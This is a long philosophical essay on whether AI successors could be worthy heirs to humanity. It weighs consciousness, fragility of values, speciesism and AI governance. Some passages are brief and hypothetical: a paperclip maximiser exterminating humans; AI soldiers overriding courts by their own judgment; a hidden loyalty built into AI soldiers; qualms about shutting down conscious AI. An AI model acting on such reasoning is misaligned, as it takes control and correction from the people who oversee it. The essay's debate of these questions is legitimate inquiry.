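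Some people object to using consciousness as an argument against AI successors at all. *A reflection on the posts I have written* criticises those who dismiss any AI civilisation because they assume consciousness is narrowly bounded, perhaps confined to living organisms. Its author wants a specific ethical reason for treating AI systems differently, beyond their not being human. This is a fair complaint about overconfidence, but it doesn't refute the condition that an heir must be conscious, which a person can accept without knowing which machines are conscious.

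A better objection is that consciousness is far from enough. A pig is conscious, and people have reasons not to hurt it, but nobody would put it in charge of a country. Christiano asked separately whether an AI could suffer and whether it would make a good successor. In the discussion of his essay, he said that an AI's preferences mattered much more than its experiences, because a powerful AI would fill the world with whatever it wanted. If it wanted something dull, any happiness it produced would be accidental, so there would not be much of it.

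### The detail of human values

Yudkowsky set the most demanding condition in *Value is Fragile* (2009), arguing that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human "morals and metamorals" reliably and in detail. Metamorals are the standards people use to revise their morals. A slaveholder's grandson uses them when he realises that he owes the people his family enslaved the same fairness he owes his neighbours.

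Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy full of successors who did not look or live like humans, even if he could not share their pleasures or follow their life stories. But he argues that such a galaxy will not come about by default, and he supports this by imagining the loss of one human value at a time.

Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. A mind with nearly every human value except the wish to avoid repetition might find the single best experience available and replay it forever. Another mind might enjoy everything humans enjoy but not care whether its feelings were about anything real. It would feel that it had made a discovery, found a lover or helped a friend without having done any of these things. A third might care about discovery and friendship but not about experience, so it would make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether this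 third mind is possible.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent being need not get bored, even though curiosity is useful. He uses a standard problem in AI, the trade-off between exploring new options and exploiting the best one found so far. Imagine someone who will eat 3,000 dinners in a city and wants only the best food. She might try 50 restaurants, decide that trying another wasn't worth the probable disappointment, and order the same dish at the same table for the remaining 2,950 dinners. Most people would hate that, because they want novelty for its own sake. This desire evolved because exploring helped their ancestors, but a designed mind could explore exactly as much as was useful.

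Critics have pointed out that "useful" covers a lot. The standard example of a dangerous AI in these discussions is the paperclip maximiser, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would still need to master physics and spaceflight, learn to dismantle planets, and might have to outwit rivals in other galaxies. The story of how it did this could be more interesting than human history, but there might be no one to read it. The maximiser would also abandon physics as soon as physics stopped helping it make paperclips.

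Animals are a more serious problem for the thesis. It implies that a planet of contented chimpanzees, or of *Homo erectus*, would be worth almost nothing, because it would lack detailed human values. Most people would think such a planet worth something, and would not expect that value to vanish at one particular ancestor as they went back through human evolution. Yudkowsky left some room for this in the discussion below the essay. He thought an evolved alien species would very probably have something like pleasure and pain, might well have human-like boredom, and probably would not have a sense of humour. He thought a paperclip maximiser that grew out of self-improving software was unlikely to have boredom either.

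*In Praise of Boredom*, also by Yudkowsky, gives a much shorter list. He names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, though he calls the attempt to pick them a fool's errand. In his view, losing any one of them would lose most of the future's expected value, but people might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved all three. A successor could meet this standard much more easily than it could inherit human morals in detail, and it could do so while disagreeing with humans about almost everything else.

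### Whether small differences ruin everything

A small difference in values could become a total loss in two ways. First, good things may depend on each other, so that their values multiply instead of adding up. A friendship in which neither friend feels anything has much less than half the value of a real one. Suppose a good future has ten ingredients and a successor keeps 90% of each. It keeps 90% of the total value if the ingredients add up, but only about 35% if they multiply. With a hundred ingredients that multiply, it would keep less than 0.01%. Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose omission would be fatal, but not that every omission would be.

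The other way is through optimisation, which means pushing relentlessly towards whatever scores highest. If an AI is put in charge of a valley and told to count grain but not birdsong, it will drain the last marsh for a tiny gain in the harvest. It will do this without ill will towards birds, simply because the marsh adds nothing to its score.

The result changes if birdsong counts even slightly. Suppose the AI gives it a tenth of the weight it gives grain, and each extra acre of either adds less value than the last, following the square-root rule that Hong used for groups. The AI's best plan is then to leave about 1% of the valley to the birds, since each use gets land in proportion to the square of its weight. In a galaxy, 1% would be an immense amount. But if every acre of grain is worth as much as the one before, the birds get nothing again. So the size of the error matters less than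 whether successors give a human value any weight, and whether the things they want more become less valuable to them as they get more of them.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people expect too little of unaligned AIs because they picture a paperclip maximiser or a mind with random preferences. It bases this partly on its author's Twitter poll, which is weak evidence about why people hold the view and no evidence about how AI systems will turn out. Still, the paperclip maximiser is an extreme case that gives no weight to any human value. Systems that learn from human writing seem more likely to end up with a distorted mixture of human aims. That mixture could be much better than paperclips, or it could leave out the aim that made the others worth having.

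People who argue about this sometimes disagree less than they think. In one long online debate, a participant who worried about unaligned AI guessed that it might capture 10 to 30% of the value of a good future. His opponent, who had been defending such AI, guessed 15% if people built it tomorrow and 25% if they built it in a century, though he said he hadn't thought much about the numbers. Both guesses have little support, but they are well above "almost nothing".

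Hanson told Yudkowsky he had read all his posts and still rejected the conclusion. He asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. If blind evolution produced them once, perhaps other processes could too. Yudkowsky replied that evolution's path looks lucky only because people judge it by the values it gave them.

People who hope for a good outcome without careful design usually rely on there being many successors. A single AI with overwhelming power could exclude whatever it neglected from the whole future, but a thousand AIs with different aims would have to trade, bargain and study each other, and if one neglected music, another might love it. This works only if they neglect different things, which a thousand copies of the same model would not. Competition is also dangerous in itself, since Bostrom's empty civilisation begins with many firms and no central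 ruler.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2024 essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* applies the argument to humans. If a slight mismatch in values ruins the future, then other people may be nearly as dangerous as AI. Two sisters can live together happily even if one thinks animals matter as much as people and the other thinks they hardly matter, because neither can reshape the world. But if each had a galaxy and a million years to work out what her principles imply, each might find the other's galaxy worthless or horrifying. Anyone who accepts the strictest form of the fragility of value therefore has to explain why humans can trust each other with the future.

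A commenter on *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* predicts that a machine that worked out what he would want on full reflection would reach the same result as one that started from all of humanity. He reasons that he would want it to take everyone else into account, and that a universe's resources would satisfy his selfish desires almost immediately. He may be right, but his prediction depends on his generosity rather than on his values matching everyone else's in detail.

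### Decency towards the weak

Carlsmith thinks that generosity of this kind is a separate condition. He discusses a thought experiment in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being shut inside the computers of an alien civilisation that practised something like factory farming. Yudkowsky accepted that Fridman, being nice, would not simply slaughter all the aliens to escape, even though their values would be very different from his. Carlsmith concludes that niceness must involve more than wanting the world to match one's ideal pattern. Existing creatures almost never match it, so someone with no other ethics would clear them away to make room for something better, whether paperclips or pleasure. Shiller's voluntary version of replacement avoids this, but a ruler who cared only about total well-being would still clear them away.

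Christiano's test for a good successor is based on the golden rule. He asks people to imagine simulating the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then showing its members the real world and giving them control of it. They would run perhaps a thousand times faster than we do and would soon overtake us. He calls the scheme implausible but uses it to illustrate a principle. He reasons that if we were inside the simulation, we would hope the people outside would let us out, so we should consider doing the same for others who would do so in our position.

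The last condition matters because a civilisation willing to give control to anyone would soon pass it to somebody cruel. We should therefore favour one that checks its own successors for decency. But it is hard to predict what aliens would do with power they have never had, and they might behave well only because they suspected a test. Finding a trustworthy successor this way would also mean recreating a history of predation, disease and famine, which conflicts with the policy's aim of kindness.

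Christiano later suggested measuring an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend on helping weaker agents get what they want. A very rich successor could make human lives good with even a tiny share, judging by the figures for leaving humans 1%. But a slightly kind successor could also strongly want to use the Earth for something else, and that desire might outweigh its kindness.

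Alexander argues for a minimum standard by imagining an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the planet's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and are far more advanced than humans. He bets that even Larry Page would want humanity to fight back if it could. As in the case against violent replacement, he reasons that rights come first, and he adds that aliens who would ignore them are not as superior as they think.

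Decency cannot be the only condition, since a rock never harms anyone on purpose but would not count as an heir. A wise successor might also disagree with humans about what decency requires, for instance by putting an end to meat. In *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, an interview with Carlsmith, Faggella summarises Carlsmith's more cautious hope that the successor will be a whole civilisation that has become wiser, with AI systems as tools that help people think more clearly and find out what is good.

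### Room to grow

*AI After Us* (Wright and Faggella, 2026) discusses two traits that a worthy successor needs, which Faggella elsewhere calls consciousness and autopoiesis. Biologists use "autopoiesis" for the way a living cell keeps rebuilding itself. Faggella means something more ambitious, an ability to keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience. A colony of machines that had enjoyed the same sunset for a million years would have consciousness without autopoiesis, so Faggella would not call it worthy, even if it were also kind.

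In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom gives a reason for wanting growth. He pictures the ways of living open to animals as a small region inside a larger one open to humans, with still larger regions open to enhanced humans and posthumans. A chimpanzee cannot imagine what it is like to argue about philosophy, and humans may be just as unable to imagine what lies in those larger regions. Some of it could be extremely valuable. If so, a successor that kept only what present-day humans appreciate would miss it, just as an heir that kept only what chimpanzees appreciate would have no literature.

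Weaver, a researcher also featured by The Trajectory, goes further and argues that intelligence should expand the range of possible goals and values instead of pursuing goals fixed in advance. But some new goals are bad, and an AI that invented new forms of torture would also expand that range.

Critics doubt that Faggella has given growth the direction it needs. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, describes how Faggella starts from "potentia", roughly the spark of life, and concludes that humans have a duty to create a superior species and step aside. Shapiro, who says he once believed something similar, asks by what standard humanity is inferior. He adds that superiority would not entitle a being to the cosmos. Humans try to preserve many weaker species, and machines might not, so humans could be the better judges of what is worth keeping.

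Trying to define growth precisely enough to measure is another danger. One commenter on *Alignment and succession* warns against maximising any formal quantity, such as entropy, a measure of disorder, or Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can reproduce a thing. Random numbers score very highly on complexity because no short program can reproduce them, and a formula that ranks a huge table of random numbers as the most valuable object possible has failed as a measure of value.

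### Individuals, art and curiosity

Alexander's 2024 essay makes the choice less abstract by describing two possible futures. In the optimistic one, AI systems and cyborgs settle the galaxy while most humans stay on Earth or gradually die out. Their art is as hard for people today to understand as *Ulysses* would be for a caveman, but it is still art. They also have political quarrels and monuments to great robots of the past. In the pessimistic one, a paperclip maximiser kills everyone and erases human history, because the records are made of atoms it can use. Alexander expects the default outcome to fall somewhere between the two, and could regard it as fine or catastrophic depending on the details.

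He would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were clearly distinct individuals. Millions of instances of a chatbot can run at once, but they might work together more like the cells of one body than the citizens of a nation. If one instance lost nothing when another was deleted, there might be no friendship among them and no reason to mourn.

Although the end of separate individuals would be a loss to us, it isn't obvious that our successors would be worse off. A single enormous mind with rich experiences might not need company. Humans value individuality partly because each of us is confined to one brain, and it would be parochial to require every successor to have the same limitation. The better argument for separate individuals is the practical one that they can notice each other's mistakes, whereas a single mind would have nobody else to point out its errors.

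Curiosity is more likely to survive than art because almost every goal requires some science. Alexander suspects that music is a side effect of how human brains work, and that much art comes from a drive to show off. An AI without rivals or admirers might never make music. Ljudmila, a digital arts organisation in Ljubljana, published an essay on whether superintelligent descendants might find it worthwhile, by their own standards, to go on making and appreciating art. If they did, that would be a more convincing inheritance than a museum they were programmed to maintain.

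No item on Alexander's list is plausible as a strict requirement. People who don't care for music are not lesser humans, and a successor could replace music with something better that has no human name. Alexander himself offers the list as things that enthusiasts for replacement should think about, not as rules.

### Five candidates

Particular successors differ considerably in how well they meet these conditions. Some entries below are judgements, and others follow from how the candidate is defined.

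| Candidate | Descent | Consciousness | Human values | Growth | Decency | Individuals, art, curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | Yes | Probably not | No | In power only | No | Science as a tool |
| Blissful machines with no other interests | Yes | Yes | Pleasure only | No | Harmless at best | No |
| Conscious, curious AIs indifferent to humans | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | No | Yes |
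| AIs that share human values and protect humans | Yes | Not guaranteed | Yes | If their values can develop | Yes | Probably |
| Uploaded humans after centuries of competition | Yes | At risk | Wearing away | Where it pays | At risk | At risk |

All five candidates descend from humans, so descent can't distinguish an heir from a disaster. The uploaded humans have the strongest claim to descent, whether or not an upload is the same person as the original. But suppose employers can copy any upload and choose the most productive. They will prefer a version that gives up sleep, jokes and weekends, and its copies will soon take most of the jobs. After a few centuries, the direct descendants of human minds might have less in common with people today than a well-designed AI would.

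The AIs that protect humans have the best claim to count as heirs, though they may not be conscious. A lack of consciousness would matter less in them than in the other successors, because the humans they protect will be conscious and, if the AIs share human values, they will care whether anyone is.

Several of the conditions conflict, most obviously human values and growth. If people in 1700 had fixed their values in a machine ruler, it might still be defending slavery. But a successor free to revise any of its values could discard sympathy. Yudkowsky's metamorals offer a compromise, since they would let values change in ways that people would recognise as improvement. People could still dispute whether a changed value had been corrupted.

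Some human values also conflict with decency. People are often kind to strangers, but they keep billions of animals in factory farms. A successor that faithfully copied human values might therefore treat humans, once they were the weaker species, much as humans treat pigs. A decent heir would have to leave out some human values.

Treating others decently takes resources that could go to growth. The conscious, curious AIs in the table might enjoy each other's company and still cover Italy with computers because it was a convenient place to put them. Leaving Italy to the people who live there would slow the AIs' growth slightly, and only an heir that cared about someone weaker would accept the delay.

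Protecting humans may conflict with treating the successors decently. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both unaligned AI and the mistreatment of AI. Training a conscious being to want nothing but our safety, and shutting it down when it wanted something else, would be an ugly way to treat a person. So people might have wronged the candidate with the best row in the table when they made it.

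Individuality can threaten consciousness and art, because separate individuals may compete until neither gives them an advantage. A central authority could limit the competition, but it would then have so much power that anything it left out could be missing everywhere.

Decency does more than any other condition to make these conflicts bearable, because decent successors leave humans alive. If the successors forget music or end up with a slightly wrong sense of boredom, living humans can still have both and can object to the loss. A successor that replaces humanity has to preserve everything worth keeping by itself.

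## Whether loyalty to humanity is a reason or a prejudice

Many people would reject a successor solely because it was not human, even if it preserved everything worth keeping. Larry Page called this attitude a prejudice.

### Page's charge against Musk

Page and Musk were close friends until they fell out over AI. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) places both men at a three-day party for Musk's 44th birthday in July 2015, at a Napa Valley resort. According to Business Insider's *Larry Page accused Elon Musk of favoring human species over digital life* (2023), Page said there that humans would eventually merge with machines, and called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to the digital life forms of the future. *Should The Future Be Human?* quotes Musk's reply: "I am pro-human, I fucking like humanity, dude." Fortune (2023), drawing on Walter Isaacson's biography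 of Musk, instead places the quarrel at a birthday party in 2013.

Musk told the story again in court in April 2026, while suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission as a nonprofit. He testified that Page had predicted an AI utopia, and that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "specieist" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). The story suited his case, and much of what the public knows about the quarrel comes from him, so it is safer to treat the insult as an argument to test than as a record of what Page believes.

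Musk admitted the preference and denied that it was a fault. Whether he was right depends on what Page meant. Page may have meant that Musk would give a digital mind's pain less weight merely because the mind was digital, which would be speciesism in the usual sense. Or he may have meant only that Musk did not want humans to disappear. Scott Alexander asks whether a Native American would have been racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out her people. She obviously would not, because she could think that English lives mattered exactly as much as her neighbours' and still want her neighbours to survive. Musk's preference is harder to judge if nobody gets killed.

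### Singer's argument and digital minds

The philosopher Peter Singer made the charge of speciesism famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). His principle of equal consideration of interests gives similar interests the same weight, whoever has them. A racist violates it by discounting the pain of people of another race. Singer argues that someone who discounts a pig's pain because it is a pig makes the same mistake. Equal consideration does not require equal treatment, since a pig has no interest in voting.

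Singer treats killing separately from pain. He thinks killing a being is more serious if it is aware of itself as existing over time, as most humans are. He bases this on awareness rather than species, so he would give the same protection to a self-aware being of another species, but not to a human who had permanently lost that awareness.

This argument doesn't depend on what a being is made of. If a program could feel pain as bad as a person feels from a burnt hand, its pain would count as much as the person's. If it expected to exist tomorrow and had plans for that day, deleting it would be about as serious as killing a person. Anyone who accepted this for intelligent aliens but not for programs would have to explain why being made of silicon makes a moral difference.

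But Page can't justify replacement with this argument alone. Human interests, including the interest in having grandchildren, also get equal weight, and a mind that nobody has built has no interests to discount. He would need a further premise, such as the total view or Shiller's principle that people should create better-off successors. Singer is a utilitarian and might accept such a premise, but his readers can reject speciesism without becoming utilitarians.

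In a passage that BioEdge (2025) reproduces, the philosopher Shelly Kagan objects that Singer calls it mere prejudice to care more about human pain than about equally intense animal pain, but gives no argument for this. Kagan adds that little except intuition supports drawing a moral line between beings that can feel and things that can't. If so, both sides start from something they can't prove. Kagan would give extra weight to potential persons, but this would hardly favor humans over AI systems that were already persons.

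### Williams and the benevolent invaders

Bernard Williams gave the best-known philosophical defence of favouring humans, aimed mainly at Peter Singer. He presented it in a talk that The Daily Princetonian (2002) reported on, and the text was published after his death as *The Human Prejudice*.

Williams thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which humans could be important or unimportant. In his view, humans are simply more important to other humans, and a belief in human rights requires nothing more.

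Singer would ask for a reason to favour humans, and Williams replies that "it's a human being" already is one. When people hear that there are humans in a burning building, they send fire engines without asking how intelligent the occupants are. Racists have rarely given "he's black" as their whole reason. When challenged, they falsely claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral. People who favour humans don't usually rely on a further claim of this kind, and Williams doubts that one would help. Humans have literature and insects don't, but it is hard to see how that bears on whether we may kill insects. Williams admits that this difference from racism doesn't prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice.

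He then asks why self-awareness should count if being human doesn't. If self-awareness counts because people value it, then being human should count too, because people also value humanity. If it counts because the universe is simply better for containing it, that answer relies on the cosmic point of view again.

One part of Williams's defence doesn't apply well to AI. He observes that the only moral question about animals is how humans should treat them, because animals can't ask for a justification or offer one. A white man who thought the only moral question about black people was how white people should treat them would already be prejudiced. Unlike animals, an AI system might argue its own case, perhaps better than most of us could argue ours. Williams saw that creatures able to do this would raise a new question, and he used visitors from space to explore it.

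If aliens come to destroy us, we fight back. Williams finds it harder to say what people should do about aliens who are kind, reasonable and long experienced at running peaceful societies. These aliens have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture is destructive, so they will painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their customs. In the most extreme version, they study human history and conclude that humans are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone.

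Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators and resisters. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to the species, which he argues is an ethical idea that people already use all the time. People don't spell it out because no other creature on Earth can make the same appeal for its own species. The collaborators want principles that any rational being could share, and those principles might recommend human extinction. If the collaborators hesitated, they couldn't rule out that their hesitation was another prejudice. Williams thinks "Which side are you on?" would then be the only question left.

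This argument is powerful against a collaborator who cares only about total well-being, but less powerful against one who believes in individual rights, because she could object to being killed without appealing to her species. She would need to appeal to loyalty, or something like it, only if the aliens persuaded everyone to stop having children instead of killing them.

### Savulescu, Singer and the honest racist

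Singer answered Williams's question by saying he was on "the side that does what is right" (quoted in Grau 2016, *A Sensible Speciesism?*). He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could find no alternative to removing humanity, but if one did, Singer would reject the instinct to back his own species. Williams meant the example to show what a bad conclusion impartial thinking could lead to. Singer was prepared to accept that conclusion, so the example will best persuade people who already find it absurd.

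In a longer reply, as Grau describes it, the bioethicist Julian Savulescu argues that racism could have exactly the structure that Williams finds in loyalty to humanity. A racist could drop the false claims about intelligence and say only that white people matter more to him. We would still call him prejudiced, so false claims can't be all that is wrong with racism. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, not how they could work. Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, also thinks readers have misunderstood the essay. But even on a fair reading, Williams doesn't fully explain why racism without false claims is wrong and loyalty to humanity isn't.

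Part of an explanation may be that, as Williams notes in passing, people with critical views tend to oppose group loyalty in dominant groups and support it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. Humans dominate pigs, but they would be the weaker party if they faced a superintelligence. Their loyalty might then look more like a Basque's attachment to Basque culture than a white supremacist's attachment to his race. This would not excuse mistreating digital minds that humans could still copy and delete as they liked.

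Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu also change the burning building case in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (2016). Their rescuer has time to save either a permanently unconscious human or a kind extraterrestrial with all the abilities of a person. They think she must save the extraterrestrial. If the human is also a person, they accept that she may be allowed to choose the human. They suggest that this partiality could rest on the history through which humans developed their abilities together, but they consider this a weak reason that applies only once she has met her duties to persons of every kind.

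Someone can therefore be loyal to humans and still treat AI systems decently. *Slandering Speciesism* makes a similar point. According to its abstract, people have treated being human as enough for full moral standing but never as necessary, since they readily imagine creatures they would recognise as equals, such as the crowd in the *Star Wars* cantina.

Some defenders of humanity argue instead that humans are better than machines. Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, claims that only beings with a central nervous system can feel pain and love, and so understand what their actions do to others. He thinks this qualifies humans to lead the universe, and that nobody could manufacture or simulate a central nervous system. If a machine could feel after all, his argument would give humans no priority over it. Loyalty to humanity doesn't require humans to be better than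 machines, just as parents can love their children without thinking them better than other children.

### Chimpanzees, llamas and relatives

Nina Panickssery's opposition to replacing humanity rests on a kind of family feeling, though she would accept slow change if each generation endorsed the next. She concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans. But she would not kill or sterilise her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she feels much the same about her species.

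Panickssery illustrates this with two stories about chimpanzees. In one, the chimpanzees gradually evolve into humans. In the other, they raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become highly intelligent and morally good. The llamas then peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She accepts the first kind of change and rejects the second.

Most people will probably share her reaction, but they may be reacting to the llamas sterilising the chimpanzees, and ancestry may have little to do with it. If the chimpanzees had freely stopped breeding, the story would be sad rather than outrageous. Apart from the planet, the llamas also inherit nothing from the chimpanzees, whereas AI systems learn from human writing. A closer comparison would be llamas that the chimpanzees had adopted and taught everything they knew, and people generally think an adopted child continues a family.

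Panickssery doesn't require our descendants to be biological either. She might accept descendants who had evolved inside an accurate computer simulation, as long as the people in it really lived and each life mattered for its own sake. One reader objected that he also had an inborn urge to hurt people who opposed him, and worked hard to suppress it. An instinct to prefer one's own kind therefore needs some defence beyond being inborn. Samuel Scheffler and G. A. Cohen each suggest a way to defend it, by looking at what people already value.

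### What the living need from later generations

Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), asks readers to imagine that they will live a full life but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In another version, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early, but everyone becomes infertile. He thinks people in either world would lose confidence in much of what they do. A cancer researcher whose treatment was fifty years away could not expect it to reach any patients, and an engineer might not see the point of making bridges safer for the next century.

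Scheffler finds it striking that people stay fairly calm about everyone now alive dying. He concludes that, in some respects, the existence of strangers not yet born matters more to us than our own survival. If he is right, the last generations would lose a great deal even if extinction were painless, and Shiller would find it harder to show that they were sacrificing little. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt replied that many activities are worth doing for their own sake, regardless of who comes later. This seems true of playing chess but less true of cancer research.

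Scheffler also connects valuing a thing with wanting it to last. It would be odd to say that you valued the Welsh language but didn't mind whether anyone kept speaking it. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he argues that because people already love things that only later generations can keep going, they have reasons to care about the future that are quite different from charity towards strangers.

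None of this obviously favours humans. Pugh and colleagues note that Scheffler himself doubts that partiality towards humanity as such makes sense. His argument shows that the living need somebody to come after them, but it leaves open whether AI systems would meet that need.

### Keeping what is already here

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, argues for a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Sometimes people value a thing as the particular thing it is. Pugh and colleagues give the example of the Great Pyramid, which we would have reason not to demolish even if we could build a better one on the same spot. People also value things because of their own relationship to them, as a family might keep a shabby dining table that a grandfather had made. A review of Cohen's collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* lists a further ground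 for this bias, that we should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything.

Cohen applied this to human beings. He would not want genetic engineers to remove all our bad traits, partly because those traits are part of what makes us the particular creatures we cherish. He thought the kind of value humans have is a reason to preserve them, and that a further reason is "that they are us".

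Cohen's view challenges the case for replacement more directly than Scheffler's does. Shiller compares the lives that two futures would contain, whereas Cohen also cares about what exists now. If artificial lives were only slightly better than human ones, Cohen could reject replacement without disputing that they were better. But he conceded that a large enough gain can outweigh the bias toward what exists, though people should still mourn what they lose. A supporter of replacement who expects AI minds to produce a hundred times as much well-being will say the gain is large enough.

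Pugh and colleagues suspect that Cohen may only be describing status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever one already has. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (Sass 2021) shows how someone who wants the best outcome could explain many of Cohen's examples by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. The Great Pyramid, for example, has stood for about 4,500 years, and no replacement could have that history. On this view, humanity's history would also add to its value, but a sufficiently good successor could still be worth more.

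In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) prefers an explanation he calls object-affecting, which resembles the person-affecting view but applies to valuable objects instead of people. On this view, demolishing the old pyramid would be bad for that pyramid, while a pyramid that nobody builds loses nothing. This would explain why a better replacement doesn't simply cancel the loss.

A gentle extinction is a problem for all these versions because it destroys no existing person. Cohen's argument applies only if the valuable thing is something larger, such as humanity itself, which survives even though all its members are eventually replaced. We then have to say which new members continue it and which end it.

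### Being allowed to refuse

Even if loyalty to humanity is a good reason to favour humans, it may only permit people to do so. Pugh and colleagues imagine a man who can save either two strangers drowning on one side of a pier or his brother on the other. He may save his brother, but two deaths are still worse than one, and a passer-by who knew none of them should normally save the two. Similarly, humanity might be entitled to choose itself even if a world of AI minds would be better. Shiller could agree, since he never claimed that refusing to hand AI the future would be wrong.

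Critics who call replacing humanity with AI a betrayal need more than permission to favor humanity. They could argue that a mother who left her child to drown to save two strangers would have produced the better result but still betrayed her child. Replacement could likewise be a betrayal without making the world worse. But the mother owes her child something, and critics would have to show that humans owe humanity something comparable, which would be a much stronger tie than the weak partiality that Pugh and colleagues describe.

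Williams's own theory of reasons makes this harder. As Grau explains, Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound reasoning could lead her to it from motives she already has, including her loyalties. Most people have many motives that could lead them to defend humanity. A committed successionist might have none, and could answer "Which side are you on?" by choosing the machines. Williams could oppose her, but his theory wouldn't let him say she was ignoring a reason she had.

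### Members, ways of life and traditions

Whether AI systems could continue what Scheffler and Cohen want to protect depends on what that is. For example, the members of a choir in a Welsh mining town might have taught each other the same hymns since 1880 and want the choir to outlast them.

If they care about members of the species, only humans can keep the choir going. This fits Cohen's phrase "they are us", but only some of Scheffler's examples. A cancer researcher needs human patients, because machines don't get cancer, while a mathematician needs only someone who will use her theorem. The word "us" may also include machines. Savulescu imagines discovering that half the people around us have always been made of silicon. He expects we wouldn't be much bothered, and concludes that species doesn't matter morally. Grau concludes instead that the everyday idea of a human being was never about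 chemistry, so our silicon neighbours would still be human. If Grau is right, one of the better defences of loyalty to humanity already covers some machines. But those neighbours would have lived and worked among us for years, unlike a chatbot.

Perhaps the singers care about a way of life. It includes running out of breath, singing together on free evenings after work, hearing an old tenor's voice fail and singing at his funeral. A program without a body could produce a perfect recording without any of this. If that is what matters, a successor would have to live and age roughly as humans do, which rules out most of the AI systems that enthusiasts imagine. But the singers of 1880 worked down the mine and today's singers work in call centres, so the way of life can change a good deal before anyone says it has ended.

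Or they may care about the tradition. Its bearer could be anyone who learns the hymns from earlier members, loves them, and is ready to improve them and pass them on. Suppose the singers spent ten years teaching a conscious AI, and it came to care about the hymns, argued with the conductor about tempo and wrote a new descant. It would be hard to explain why the AI carried less of the tradition than a teenager who had moved to the town last year. An AI that also met the other conditions for being an heir could give Scheffler's mathematician, and perhaps the choir, the later generation they need.

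Some people might accept even less. In a comment published with Scheffler's lectures, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin asked whether we want to preserve the things we value or the practice of valuing. If only the practice matters, AI systems that had forgotten the hymns and valued something else would do just as well, but few choirs would be satisfied with that.

But an AI's ability to carry on the tradition is no reason to get rid of the people who already do. Cohen's bias would favour keeping them even if better replacements were available. Scheffler's argument gives the living a reason to want successors, who could include both human children and AI systems. The tradition reading supports AI successors most strongly if humans are going to die out anyway, because the last people would then have good reason to teach the tradition to AI systems.

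## Letting AI govern while humans live on

If AI governed while humans lived on, nobody would have to die or stop having children, so loyalty to humanity gives less reason to object to this than to AI replacing humans. People would, however, give up the final say over law, money and force. Whether that is a serious loss depends partly on what governments are for.

### The state as a service provider

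In an October 2026 essay arguing for handing government to AI, Scott Alexander contrasts two views of the state. On the nationalist view, the state is the highest expression of a people's life, so its leaders should come from that people. On the liberal view, which he prefers, the state is a service provider that helps individuals get what they want by keeping order, redistributing money and coordinating projects that nobody could manage alone. Alexander argues that if robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than humans, cities would eventually use robots. He sees no reason to treat legislators or presidents differently, and points out that everyone already calls the president a public servant.

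Comparing AI government to a city hiring a rubbish contractor works well for tasks like issuing passports or forecasting floods, because almost everyone wants the same result. It works less well when people want different things. Suppose that in a dry year a river can either water a valley's almond orchards or keep its salmon alive. A very capable AI could predict the effects of each choice, and it might find a compromise nobody had thought of. If the conflict remained, somebody would still have to decide whose loss mattered more, which competence alone doesn't settle. A city can also dismiss a bad contractor, but an AI that commanded the army would be much harder to remove.

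### Soldiers loyal to democracy

Alexander's argument is strongest when applied to the army. A would-be tyrant in a democracy needs workers to keep the economy running and soldiers to obey, and enough of them would refuse if a president abolished elections. Once AI systems can do both jobs, a handful of officials could take over without persuading anybody.

Alexander considers several safeguards and finds problems with all of them. If AI soldiers obey the president, the president can stage a coup. If they need orders from the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff together, those officials can divide the country among themselves. A system in which 51% of voters approved every order with a private digital key might work, but he doubts anyone would adopt it. He therefore proposes soldiers who are loyal to democracy itself rather than to any person or group. He argues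 that democracies already depend on what their soldiers believe, and that AI soldiers would make that dependence more final.

He calls this model, the weakest of his five, "Kemalist AI". The name recalls the Turkish army, which long saw itself as the guardian of the republic that Kemal Atatürk founded. Turkish generals overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, claiming both times to be protecting the republic. AI soldiers could be far more honest than those generals and still face a similar problem. If two candidates both claimed to have won an election and a divided court sided with one of them, the soldiers would have to decide whether to accept the ruling, and if they relied on their own judgment, they would in effect be choosing the president.

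The companies that make the soldiers would be another danger, because a company that could instil loyalty to democracy could also instil a hidden loyalty to itself. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, Hedges interviews the historian Jill Lepore, who shares Alexander's fear of the people wielding AI but concludes instead that the companies need public oversight. Alexander's plan seems to require this too, since somebody would have to inspect the soldiers before giving them weapons.

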